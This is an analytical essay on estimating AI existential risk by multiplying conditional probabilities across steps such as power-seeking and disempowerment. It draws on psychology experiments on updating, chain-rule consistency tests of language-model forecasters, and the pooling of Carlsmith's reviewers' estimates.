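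This is partly a joke at his opponent's expense, but it carries the same risk that Harms warns about. If people notice the danger, unite and win, they have shown a good deal of competence and alarm, so a ban should look more likely than it did at the start. If the five 80% figures are unconditional, the chance that all five things happen could be as high as 80%. Harms may still be right to doubt any one of them. For example, he doubts that people would be frightened enough to mobilise in time, and thinks governments might respond to an AI-made bioweapon by racing to build superintelligence themselves. But those doubts have to be strong enough to justify a low number by themselves.

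Another commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that the case for survival is mostly a list of alternatives, any one of which would be enough. That is true of the five stages as a whole, since humanity survives if any of them goes well. The objection doesn't answer Harms here, because he is listing what one of those alternatives requires.

Harms would replace all five stages with two. People might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a warning shot frightened them, or they might build it and things might be fine anyway. With two stages, a forecaster has fewer chances to forget an update but also fewer reminders of what has to happen, which was Carlsmith's reason for using more. When the stages are merged, Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if people build superintelligent agents. Harms thinks anyone who gives less than 5% is overconfident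 or uninformed. Merging the stages makes this disagreement easier to see but doesn't show who is right.

The argument about deference also applies to Bentham's Bulldog, because he wrote his estimate in response to Yudkowsky and Soares. If ordinary training fails, better methods fail and nobody shuts the AI down, they will have been right three times about things he thought unlikely. He should then give their view of the last stage much more weight than he does today.

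His total also limits how much weight he can give them at the start. Suppose that on their worldview each of the last four stages has a 95% chance of going badly, and that they agree with him about the first. Their worldview then implies a 73% risk. If his overall risk is really 2.6%, he can't give that worldview more than about a 3.5% chance of being right, because a larger chance would push the total above 2.6% even if every other worldview implied no risk.

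Bentham's Bulldog considers whether to defer to people with high estimates, and recognises that even a small chance that they are right should raise his own. He is wary of deferring much, because he thinks someone who had deferred to such people about earlier existential risks would have a poor record, and because those with the highest estimates seem to him to hold unusual views on many other subjects. His 2.6% holds only if these reasons justify giving Yudkowsky and Soares's worldview a probability of at most about 1 in 28.

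## Whether people update enough when they suppose earlier steps true

Readers can't check whether Bentham's Bulldog conditioned each estimate on the earlier stages, as he says he did. But psychologists have long tested how people revise probabilities, mostly on problems simple enough to have a known answer, and their results give some idea of how far to trust such a claim.

### Learning a fact and supposing it

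People often change their minds too little even when the evidence is in front of them. The psychologist Ward Edwards described this in 1968 and called it conservatism. In his best-known example, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and eight of them are red. The probability that this is the mostly red bag is now 97%, but people typically say 70% to 80%.

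The bags work like worldviews, since each sets the probability of every draw. Someone who answers 75% treats the twelve chips as if there were only about four, in the same proportions. A forecaster who discounted the evidence this heavily in the five-step example would get about 16% instead of 29.6%, close to the result for the forecaster who moved each later figure only halfway.

The people Edwards described had seen the chips, whereas a forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps came true. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested in *Updating* whether supposing a fact has the same effect as learning it. In the experiment most like a forecast, sixty Princeton students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, various swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Twenty first saw the real result from another state, twenty only supposed that result, and the rest were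 given no result.

A win in one state suggests that Clinton was doing well overall, so it should raise the estimate for the next. Students who learned the first result gave the second state an average of 64%, compared with 51% for those who heard nothing. Those who only supposed the first result gave 53%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 51%.

Learning the result also made the students more accurate. Zhao and colleagues scored the answers by squared error, where lower is better. The students who learned the result scored 0.18, and those who supposed it scored 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

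Supposing moved the average by two points, compared with thirteen for learning. A forecaster who made only about two-thirteenths of each update in the five-step example would get about 10%, not much better than the 7.8% she would get without updating. This illustration is rough because the groups were small and the two-point shift could be chance.

The other two experiments gave less clear results. Students watched a deck of twenty cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square, and then estimated what was on one half of a hidden card after either seeing or supposing what was on the other half. Those who supposed were less accurate in both experiments, with average errors of 16 and 21 percentage points, against 9 and 13 for those who saw. But in the first experiment their answers were also further from 50%, so supposing didn't simply pull answers toward the middle. Only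 the election experiment included a group with nothing to suppose, so only it shows directly how little the supposition changed people's estimates.

### Overlooking a shared source

Critics of multi-step estimates worry that forecasters miss correlations between the steps. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people neglect correlation even after detailed instructions explain it. They paid participants to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the average of A's estimate with each of the other three.

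Participants in the second group had to pass a quiz in which they calculated such messages. They could work out the original four estimates with a little arithmetic, so both groups had the same information. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's high estimate is counted several times. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, and the groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks.

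Enke and Zimmermann scored people on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. They report a median of 0.68 for people who saw the averaged messages and 0.05 for people who saw the originals. Tripling the payment for accuracy did not change the bias.

The mistake essentially disappeared when there were only two computers and one message. It also shrank when participants switched between the two kinds of task, which drew their attention to the overlap without making the arithmetic easier. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people struggle mainly to notice the problem and think it through, not to do the calculation. This should worry anyone estimating a list of six steps, because a forecaster isn't told which of her general beliefs affect several steps.

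In this experiment, though, ignoring the connection made people update too much, because they treated repeated information as new. A forecaster who treats the steps as unrelated updates too little. But forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose each of two steps is three times as likely under the fast worldview as under the alternative, but the second follows almost automatically from the first. A forecaster who starts at 50% confidence in the fast worldview should rise to about 75% when she supposes both steps true, since the second adds little to the first. If she tripled the odds twice, she would reach 90%. Correlation neglect therefore doesn't by itself imply that a multi-step estimate will be too low.

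### Judging the whole and multiplying the parts

Much evidence also suggests that people overestimate the chance of several events all happening. In a 1973 study by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most people chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%.

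Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a starker case in 1983, in which professional forecasters made the mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The typical estimate was about 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.5% for the combination, although the combination can't be more likely than the suspension.

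Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, asked about the whole and the parts in the same experiments. Forty-five students saw displays of twenty coloured shapes, flashed too briefly to count. They estimated, for example, the share of shapes that were red, the share that were red squares, and the share of red shapes that were squares. The last column of the table gives the product of the average answers for the parts, which in this example are the share of shapes that were red and the share of red shapes that were squares.

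| Display | True conditional probability | Judged conditional probability | True joint probability | Judged joint probability | Product of the judged parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination rare | 33% | 35% | 10% | 19% | 11% |
| Combination fairly common | 67% | 63% | 40% | 50% | 37% |
| Combination very common | 89% | 82% | 80% | 80% | 71% |

The students were good at conditional probabilities, perhaps because supposing that a shape is red only requires ignoring the other colours. For the two less common combinations, multiplying their estimates of the parts was more accurate than judging the whole directly. For the most common one, the direct judgement was exactly right and the product was nine points too low, because the students had underestimated both parts. Yudkowsky warned about this error, in which people avoid giving high numbers.

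In the third experiment, 557 people recruited online considered twelve pairs of real future events, such as NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. Nobody answered more than one question about the same pair. On average, people gave the first event a 46% chance, the second a 45% chance assuming the first happened, and both together a 43% chance. Multiplying 46% by 45% gives 21%, less than half the direct estimate for both.

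That gap comes from inflated direct estimates, so it doesn't prove the multiple-stage fallacy. On average, people gave 43% to both events happening and 42% to the first happening without the second. Those figures add up to 85%, but they should add up to the 46% that people gave the first event. Dividing the 46% in the ratio 43 to 42 gives a 23% chance of both events, which is close to the product. The experiment can't show whether people updated enough to reach their 45%, because nobody estimated the second event without supposing the first.

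Random error might explain why people overestimate wholes and underestimate products. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people reason in line with probability theory, but with noise that produces the apparent biases. In a simple version, someone judges a probability by recalling cases and misclassifies one in ten of them. On average, she reports a true 90% as 82% and a true 10% as 18%.

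Suppose this person faces six independent steps at 60% each, so the correct answer is 4.7%. She will put each step at 58% and multiply to get 3.8%, which is slightly too low. If she judges the whole directly, the same small error will lead her to say about 14%, nearly three times the correct answer.

### What forecasters said when asked

In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, mostly on short-term questions, to review Carlsmith's report. In a survey question about the multiple-stage fallacy, the company asked each reviewer whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction.

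The wording usefully limits the direct estimate to worlds in which all six premises are true, so a difference can't come from other routes to catastrophe, as it could with Kokotajlo's two figures. But the question opens with an explanation that a list of premises may bias people towards low numbers, which could prompt them to report a higher direct estimate. It also includes poor conditioning and a reluctance to give extreme probabilities as possible causes, and a bare answer of "higher" wouldn't show which one caused the difference.

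Carlsmith's account of the project reproduces the question but doesn't count the answers, and there seems to be no published tally. The panel's combined figures can't replace one, because combining different people's medians creates its own discrepancies. A tally would be useful, but the experiment with future events shows why it wouldn't settle whether people update enough. If most reviewers gave a higher figure directly than by multiplying their estimates for each step, they might have updated too little on the premises or overestimated the whole.

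### Chain-rule tests on AI forecasters

A person who has just estimated the parts will probably remember them when she estimates the whole. A language model can answer each question separately, so it allows a cleaner test. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked eight models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, sets of related questions. In a two-step test, the model gives the probability of one event, of a second event given the first, and of both together. A three-step test adds a third event, given the first two. In each test, the joint probability should equal the product of the others.

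They counted a set as a failure if the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, which they describe as one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the two-step test on 41% of the sets built from prediction-market questions and 66% of those built from news articles. It failed the three-step test on 30% and 54%, respectively. Under their alternative measure of inconsistency, all four rates were higher, between 45% and 71%.

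Models that broke the chain rule more severely also tended to forecast less accurately. Across the two tests, both sets of questions and both measures, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be better at both tasks. Consistency also may not cause accuracy. When they adjusted one model's answers to obey certain other consistency rules, the adjusted answers followed those rules more closely but weren't reliably more accurate.

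These failure rates don't show that AI forecasters update too little, because a set of answers fails whether the joint figure is above or below the product. Passing doesn't show that they update enough either, since a person or model that ignores the dependence in every answer will pass. The forecaster with two worldviews could give 60% for the first step, 60% for the second given the first, and 36% for both. Her answers would obey the chain rule, although her beliefs imply 75% for the second figure and 45% for the third.

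The models in the study are also old. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a forecasting company founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Even if the claim is true, trading profits don't show whether a system conditions properly on a chain of unlikely events.

### Asking the same people again

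The most direct test would be to record human forecasters' conditional probabilities for the later steps, wait until an early step came true, and ask them again. If their new estimates were well above the conditional ones, they probably updated too little when they were only supposing that the early step was true.

AI progress has already surprised forecasters in a way that could start such a test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the institute's 2022 tournament. Language models did much better than participants expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Specialists had given these results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% respectively, and superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%.

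Each result was therefore 2 to 3.5 times as likely on the specialists' view as on the superforecasters'. All three results reflect the same improvement in language models, so multiplying the ratios together to get 17 to 1 would repeat the mistake that Enke and Zimmermann's participants made. Even a ratio of 3 to 1 gives superforecasters some reason to trust the specialists more about the pace of AI. It gives them a weaker reason to trust the specialists about alignment or disempowerment, since a person can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about either.

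The benchmark results can't show whether superforecasters revised their views of the later steps. No published survey seems to have asked the same people about Carlsmith's later premises before and after an early one had largely come true, though one may exist. Good Judgment reopened its questions for a final round in May 2023, but by then its superforecasters had been able to discuss and challenge one another's answers, so any change in their estimates could have come from the discussion.

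A new survey in 2026 would face a similar difficulty. Forecasters have seen accidents, safety research and political responses as well as faster progress, and any of these could change their estimates for later steps. To separate these effects, the organisers would need the forecasters' earlier conditional probabilities and their reasons for revising them.

### Surprising steps and distant dates

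The election experiment asked students to suppose one ordinary event. By step 5 of Carlsmith's argument, a forecaster has supposed four things, including a trillion dollars of damage by AI systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine what it would be like to actually believe something they are only supposing. They ask readers to imagine that lions are roaming the neighbourhood and to say in advance what else they would then believe. The later steps of an AI catastrophe are more like the lions than like Clinton winning Ohio, so forecasters' updates may well fall further short than the students' did.

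Forecasters who write long reports have advantages over the students, who gave quick answers about a subject they had no special reason to study. A forecaster can set out her worldviews, calculate what each step implies about them, and revise her numbers over months. None of these experiments tested people who worked that way.

Researchers could check the students' answers against a deck of cards or an election result, but they can't check a conditional probability about 2070 this way. Even in 2070, they will have seen only one future, and the earlier steps may not have happened in it. The experiments are a reason to doubt a forecaster who merely says she has conditioned on all the earlier steps, but we can't use them to calculate a correction to Carlsmith's 5%.

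## Averaging conditional probabilities across experts

Averaging a panel's conditional probabilities can hide the dependence between steps, even if every member conditions perfectly. By the chain rule, each member's conditional probabilities multiply to that member's joint probability. But the product of the panel's average conditional probabilities usually differs from the average of the members' joint probabilities.

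In the two-member panel, one member is certain of the fast worldview and the other is certain of the gradual one. The organiser asks each of them for five conditional probabilities. The first answers 90% every time, and the second answers 30%. Both are right to give the same answer at every step, because the steps are independent within each worldview and someone who is certain of a worldview learns nothing about it by supposing a step true. As with the lone forecaster, their joint probabilities average 29.6%, but averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying the averages gives 7.8%. The two results differ even though every answer the organiser collected was a proper conditional probability.

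### How much weight each expert should get

Let expert i have weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to one. Expert i gives the first step probability aᵢ and gives the second step probability bᵢ on the supposition that the first is true. Combining the experts by a weighted arithmetic average is called linear pooling, and it gives:

P(first step) = Σ wᵢaᵢ and P(both steps) = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ

P(second step | first step) = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢaᵢ

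The result is still an average of the experts' conditional probabilities, but each expert's weight is now proportional to wᵢaᵢ, the original weight wᵢ times the probability aᵢ that the expert gave to the first step. For a later step, the organiser should multiply wᵢ by the joint probability the expert gave to all the earlier steps. A single forecaster reweights her worldviews in the same way.

In the two-member panel, the first member's weight therefore rises from 50% at the first step to nearly 99% at the fifth, matching the rise in the lone forecaster's confidence in the fast worldview.

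Equal weights remain correct if the experts all gave the earlier steps the same joint probability, because then the fact that those steps happened doesn't favor any expert over another. They also give the right average if everyone gives the later step the same conditional probability. Otherwise, the simple average is too low when experts who thought the earlier steps likely also tend to think the later one likely, and too high when they tend to think it unlikely.

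*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) shows another defect of averaging step by step, using an example with two experts and two events, A and B. The first expert gives A a 20% chance, and gives B a 40% chance if A happens and 60% if it doesn't. The second gives A an 80% chance, and gives B an 80% chance if A happens and 30% if it doesn't. Averaging their answers gives A a 50% chance and B a 60% chance if A happens, which makes the chance of both 30%.

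Now suppose the organiser asks about B first. The experts' beliefs haven't changed, but they now report a chance for B (56% and 70%) and a chance for A if B happens (14% and 91%). Averaging each answer across the experts and multiplying the two averages gives 33%. The average of the experts' own joint probabilities is 36% whichever event comes first. An organiser who averages step by step can therefore change the panel's answer by reordering the steps.

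The correct method is to calculate each expert's final answer separately and then average the answers, which takes a little more work. In *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions*, Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen (2018) compare this method with averaging every conditional probability first, using a model of how passengers find their way through an airport. Averaging first produces a single model that is easier to update and query, but they warn that the result doesn't follow a coherent probability model. Running each expert's model separately keeps the structure each expert had in mind, but it becomes slow with many experts or frequent updates. For a list of six steps, the extra work is multiplying six numbers for each expert.

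### When the experts agree that the steps are independent

Both members of the two-person panel think the steps are independent, but the correctly pooled probability of the second step rises from 60% to 75% given that the first is true. The pooled view therefore contains a dependence that neither member believes in. Statisticians have known since at least 1903 that averaging can create such a dependence.

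In 1977 Robert Laddaga criticised a proposal by the philosopher Keith Lehrer to combine people's probabilities by weighted averages. He thought it was a serious fault that two events can be dependent under the averaged probabilities even when everyone in the group agrees they are independent. He argued that people usually have theoretical reasons, settled in advance, for thinking events independent, and that the group's combined probabilities should preserve their agreement.

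Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue*, gave two replies. The first is a theorem about the consequences of Laddaga's demand. Suppose that exactly one of at least three possible outcomes will happen, and that the group's probability for each outcome depends only on the probabilities its members assign to that outcome and is zero if they all assign zero. Then the group's probabilities must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities. If the group must also preserve every independence its members agree on, one member has to get all the weight.

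The proof needs only a three-horse race. One expert, who has weight w, gives horse A no chance and splits her belief evenly between B and C. Everyone else splits theirs evenly between A and B and gives C no chance. Now consider the claims "A or B wins" and "B or C wins", which are both true only if B wins. Each expert regards one of these claims as certain and the other as 50% likely, so the claims are independent for every expert. In the weighted average, their probabilities are 1 − w/2 and 1/2 + w/2, and B's chance of winning is 1/2. For the claims to stay independent, the first two probabilities must multiply to the third:

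(1 − w/2)(1/2 + w/2) = 1/2

This simplifies to w(1 − w) = 0, so the expert's weight must be 0 or 1. Lehrer and Wagner also give an example with four or more outcomes that doesn't rely on anyone being certain.

*Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis* (Genest and Wagner, 1987) shows that giving up arithmetic averages doesn't help much. When there are five or more possible outcomes, a large class of reasonable-looking methods can preserve independence only by picking a single expert. Three steps that can each be true or false already have eight combined outcomes, so the result covers any realistic list of steps to catastrophe. Pennock and Wellman found that even preserving independence only between the listed events, and not between every combination of them, is impossible without either letting one expert determine the result or accepting some other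 unattractive feature.

Lehrer and Wagner's second reply is that the demand to preserve independence wasn't worth meeting anyway. Suppose someone gives four horses chances of 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. Then "the first or second horse wins" and "the second or third horse wins" are independent, since the chance that both are true is 2/9, which equals 6/9 × 3/9. But nobody who wrote down those chances would have had this independence in mind, or would care if it disappeared when a group combined its views.

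This reply is less convincing for steps to catastrophe, because a forecaster may have thought hard about whether two steps are connected. Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that experts' agreement on independence sometimes matters, as in repeated trials, and that averaging can then have puzzling results.

Repeated trials can also show why an organiser should accept the dependence. Suppose two experts agree that the tosses of a bent coin are independent, but one says it lands heads 80% of the time and the other says 20%. An organiser who trusts them equally should give heads a probability of 50% on the first toss. If that toss lands heads, the expert who said 80% looks more credible, and the probability of heads on the second toss should rise to 68%. Neither expert thinks one toss affects the other, but an organiser who kept the tosses independent would have to ignore the evidence from the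 first toss about which expert is right.

### Pooling before or after the experts update

To get a pooled conditional probability, an organiser can pool the experts' original beliefs and then suppose the first step true, or ask each expert to suppose it true and then pool their answers. Linear pooling with fixed weights usually gives different results for these two methods. Statisticians say that linear pooling does not commute with conditioning.

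Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the two results should differ. In his example, Alice and Bob advise a decision-maker about a possible disease outbreak. Alice gives a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. If the decision-maker hears only these new opinions and trusts both advisers equally, she will think a mild outbreak and a severe one equally likely.

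If she also knows what they believed before, she should trust Alice less, because Alice gave only a 10% chance to what happened. If she pools the original opinions equally and then supposes an outbreak, a mild outbreak gets a 9% chance. Yang therefore rejects the requirement that the two procedures always agree. He proposes instead that they should agree when the experts gave matching probabilities to each state that the new information rules out. In that case the experts also gave the same probability to the information itself, so learning it is no reason to trust any of them more than before.

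When a multi-step estimate gives equal weight to every expert's conditional probabilities, an expert who thought the first four steps very unlikely affects the estimate for the fifth as much as one who expected all four. When the decision-maker hears only the later opinions, she treats Alice the same way.

Several theorems show that no formula can avoid this. Pennock and Wellman describe one that Norman Dalkey published in 1975. It applies to any fixed formula that combines experts' conditional probabilities in the same way as their unconditional ones. If such a formula always gives coherent results and preserves unanimous opinions, it must return a single expert's probabilities.

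*On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*, a reply to Dalkey, rejects his assumption that the group's estimate for an event can depend only on the members' estimates for that event. The weighting rule also breaks this assumption, since an expert's influence on the second step depends on her estimate for the first. So Dalkey's theorem rules out applying the same fixed weights at every step, but not linear pooling of the joint probabilities.

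Another argument for the rule is financial. By a standard argument, individuals who don't update by conditioning can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) extends this argument to groups and concludes that a group's probabilities should also change by conditioning, which limits how the group can combine its members' views.

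The two-member panel shows how the loss could arise. Suppose the organiser prices bets on both steps at 45%, the average of the members' joint probabilities, but plans to give the members equal weight again after the first step. A trader sells her a ticket for $45 that pays $100 if both steps come true. For $36, he also buys a ticket from her that pays $60 if the first step comes true. If the first step fails, neither ticket pays and he is $9 ahead. If it comes true, he collects $60 and uses it to buy back the $100 ticket, since the organiser now puts the second step at 60%, and he is still $9 ahead.

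The organiser could avoid this loss by pricing the two steps together at 36% from the start. Her prices would then be consistent, but 36% is not the average of the members' probabilities for the two steps together.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

The effect can be large in a real panel. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the reviews of Carlsmith's report that Open Philanthropy commissioned. By 2023 it included twelve individual reviewers, nine of whom gave a probability for each of the six premises. The next table shows their answers. The product and share columns, and all the pooled figures that follow, are this report's own calculations from those answers.

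| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 43.3% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 11.3% |
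| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | about 0% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

With equal weights, the nine reviewers' products average 11.2%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 5.6%, half as much. None of the reviewers is near 5.6%. The closest below it is Tarsney at 3.5%, and the closest above is Nanda at 9.0%. But because 5.6% is close to Carlsmith's own 5.1%, someone who looked only at the averaged steps might think the panel broadly agreed with him.

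The correctly weighted figures show where the difference arises. Each row of the last two columns gives the probability that all the steps so far are true.

| Step | Simple average | Correctly weighted average | Running product, simple | Running product, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| 2. Incentives | 67.2% | 64.1% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 52.2% | 61.6% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
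| 4. Power-seeking | 57.6% | 66.1% | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 53.3% | 73.7% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 83.8% | 94.0% | 5.6% | 11.2% |

At the second step, the correct figure is *lower* than the simple average. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel thought it fairly unlikely that such systems would be possible by 2070, but each gave an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. Supposing that the systems are possible shifts weight from these two to the anonymous engineer and Thorstad, who thought the systems likely to be possible but the incentives weaker. Multiplying the simple averages therefore gives a result that is slightly too high after two steps.

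From the third step on, the correct figures are higher than the simple averages, and the gap is widest at the fifth step, disempowerment. By then Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave 95% and 80% for that step, together have 59% of the weight, up from 22% at the start. Thorstad has almost none, because he gave alignment difficulty a 0.1% chance. The simple average still counts his 0.5% for disempowerment equally, although that estimate is conditional on a situation he thinks will almost certainly never arise. Including it lowers the simple average by nearly seven percentage points.

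Thorstad's answers are extreme, but they don't account for the whole difference. Without him, the simple figure is 7.8% and the correct one is 12.6%, about 1.6 times as high. Without Kokotajlo, the most worried of the nine reviewers, the figures are 4.0% and 7.1%. Whichever reviewer is left out, the correct figure is between 1.6 and 2.4 times the simple one.

The average itself is much less stable than this ratio. Kokotajlo and Lifland together supply 73% of the total. If the organiser left out both, the average of the products would fall to 3.9%, and multiplying the averaged steps would give 2.8%. Both later worked on *AI 2027*, so their answers may be closer to one opinion counted twice than to two independent opinions. Linear pooling can't settle that, because the organiser has to choose each person's weight before she starts, even if she chooses equal weights.

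### Whether credit should carry over between steps

An organiser might reasonably doubt that an expert who gave high probabilities to the early steps deserves more trust on the later ones, as the weighting rule assumes. Aschenbrenner expected powerful AI to take longer than most of the panel did, but his optimism about correcting misaligned systems rests on other considerations, such as cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from AI itself. If powerful AI became possible early, he would have been wrong about the timing but might still be right about correction.

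If the organiser thought that being right about one step was no evidence of who would be right about the next, she should average each step separately and report 5.6%. She would then be treating every mixture of the reviewers' opinions as equally credible, including one that combined Thorstad's view of alignment with Kokotajlo's view of disempowerment. If she instead gave even odds to this assumption and to the assumption that a single reviewer is right about every step, she would report 8.4%.

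The average of products is the correct figure for a panel if the organiser wants to average what the reviewers believe about the whole argument. She can also defend the lower figure, but only if she says that she is mixing parts of different reviewers' views and explains why those parts can be separated. Simply averaging the conditional probabilities leaves that assumption unstated.

Reviewers who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others. *Multiple stages of fallacy* reports that 13 of the 15 correlations were positive. These correlations are little evidence of how well any individual reviewer conditioned, but they bear more directly on pooling, because correlation across reviewers makes the two figures differ.

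The post's calculation also leaves out one anonymous reviewer, and the post's author asks whether the post would have included the result if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

Using only the nine complete sets of answers avoids spreading Soares's few numbers over all six premises. With raw probabilities rather than the log-odds used in the post, 12 of the 15 correlations between premises are positive. The exceptions are between possibility and incentives, possibility and power-seeking, and incentives and catastrophe. The strongest correlation, 0.91, is between alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and it is still 0.86 without Thorstad. Reviewers who thought alignment was hard were much more likely to think that people would fail to contain the damage. But this shows only that the reviewers' opinions are correlated. They could hold both opinions because of a shared outlook that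 is right about alignment but wrong about disempowerment.

### What nine reviewers can't show

Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask and published only the reviews whose writers agreed. One academic economist who works on AI declined. The nine reviewers are therefore not a representative sample of AI experts, so their 11.2% is not an estimate of what experts in general believe. It also does not show that the true risk is twice what Carlsmith's method suggests, since his 5.1% came from one person's conditional probabilities, without averaging across people.

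The answers are also less exact than the arithmetic makes them look. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities of claims it described as not precisely defined, to get only a "loose sense" of what each reviewer thought. Two people who gave the same number for power-seeking may have pictured different events. Thorstad's 0.1% may express strong disbelief more than a considered choice of one in a thousand over one in a hundred, but the choice affects how much weight he gets at every later step.

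The reviewers also answered at different times. Carlsmith first posted the collection in December 2021, added Lifland's review in October 2022, and added Levinstein's in July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The table therefore combines estimates from people who had seen different amounts of progress in AI, and none of the estimates reflects progress since July 2023.

Leaving out the three reviewers without complete answers also affects the average. Wallace answered the first five steps, and including him for those steps gives 6.6% from the simple averages and 10.9% from the average of products, so the gap remains. Soares is harder to include because he used a different set of premises. His overall estimate was at least 77%, while the second anonymous reviewer put the risk below 0.001%. Adding 77% for Soares, Wallace's overall estimate of 2% and zero for the anonymous reviewer to the nine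 products would raise the average from 11.2% to about 15%, almost entirely because of Soares.

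## Medians, geometric means and simulations that draw each step separately

The inequality behind these results applies only to arithmetic averages. Many survey organisers prefer a median or a geometric mean, partly because one very worried person, such as Soares, raises them less. With these summaries, the gap between pooling first and multiplying first can reverse or disappear, but an estimate that is the same in either order can still be wrong.

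### Medians

In the final round of Good Judgment's project, in May 2023, superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises higher probabilities than he had, with medians of 80%, 90% and 58%. They gave the last three much lower probabilities than he had, with medians of 25% for power-seeking, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Their median for all six premises together was 1%, but the six separate medians multiply to only about 0.2%.

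Medians can produce this gap without any positive dependence, even though it looks like the gap that positive dependence produces. Suppose three forecasters consider two steps. The first gives them 90% and 40%, the second gives 40% and 90%, and the third gives 40% and 40%. The median for each step is 40%, and the medians multiply to 16%. But the forecasters' own joint probabilities are 36%, 36% and 16%, so the median joint probability is 36%. With arithmetic averages of the same answers, the product of the averages (32%) is instead higher than the average of the products (29%).

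Multiplying the medians can also overestimate the joint probability. If the three pairs of answers are 10% and 60%, 60% and 10%, and 60% and 60%, the product of the medians is 36%, while the median joint probability is 6%.

The median joint probability equals the product of the median steps when the forecasters fall in the same order at every step, because the same person is then in the middle each time. For example, if three forecasters give every one of five steps 30%, 60% and 90% respectively, both figures are 7.8%, while the average of their joint probabilities is 22%. The medians therefore show no gap in the situation where averaging each step first most understates the average joint probability.

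The superforecasters' figures therefore don't show that they conditioned badly. Other superforecasters joined after the first round, so the medians may come from different groups of people, and some forecasters' overall answers may not have matched the product of their six estimates. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. The product is 2.4%, more than twice their 1%, although the catastrophe question covers a longer period and doesn't require all six premises.

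Carlsmith didn't move far towards the superforecasters' numbers. He attributes their 40% for the last premise largely to a philosophical disagreement about whether losing control to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Replacing it with his own 95% would raise the product of their medians to 0.5%.

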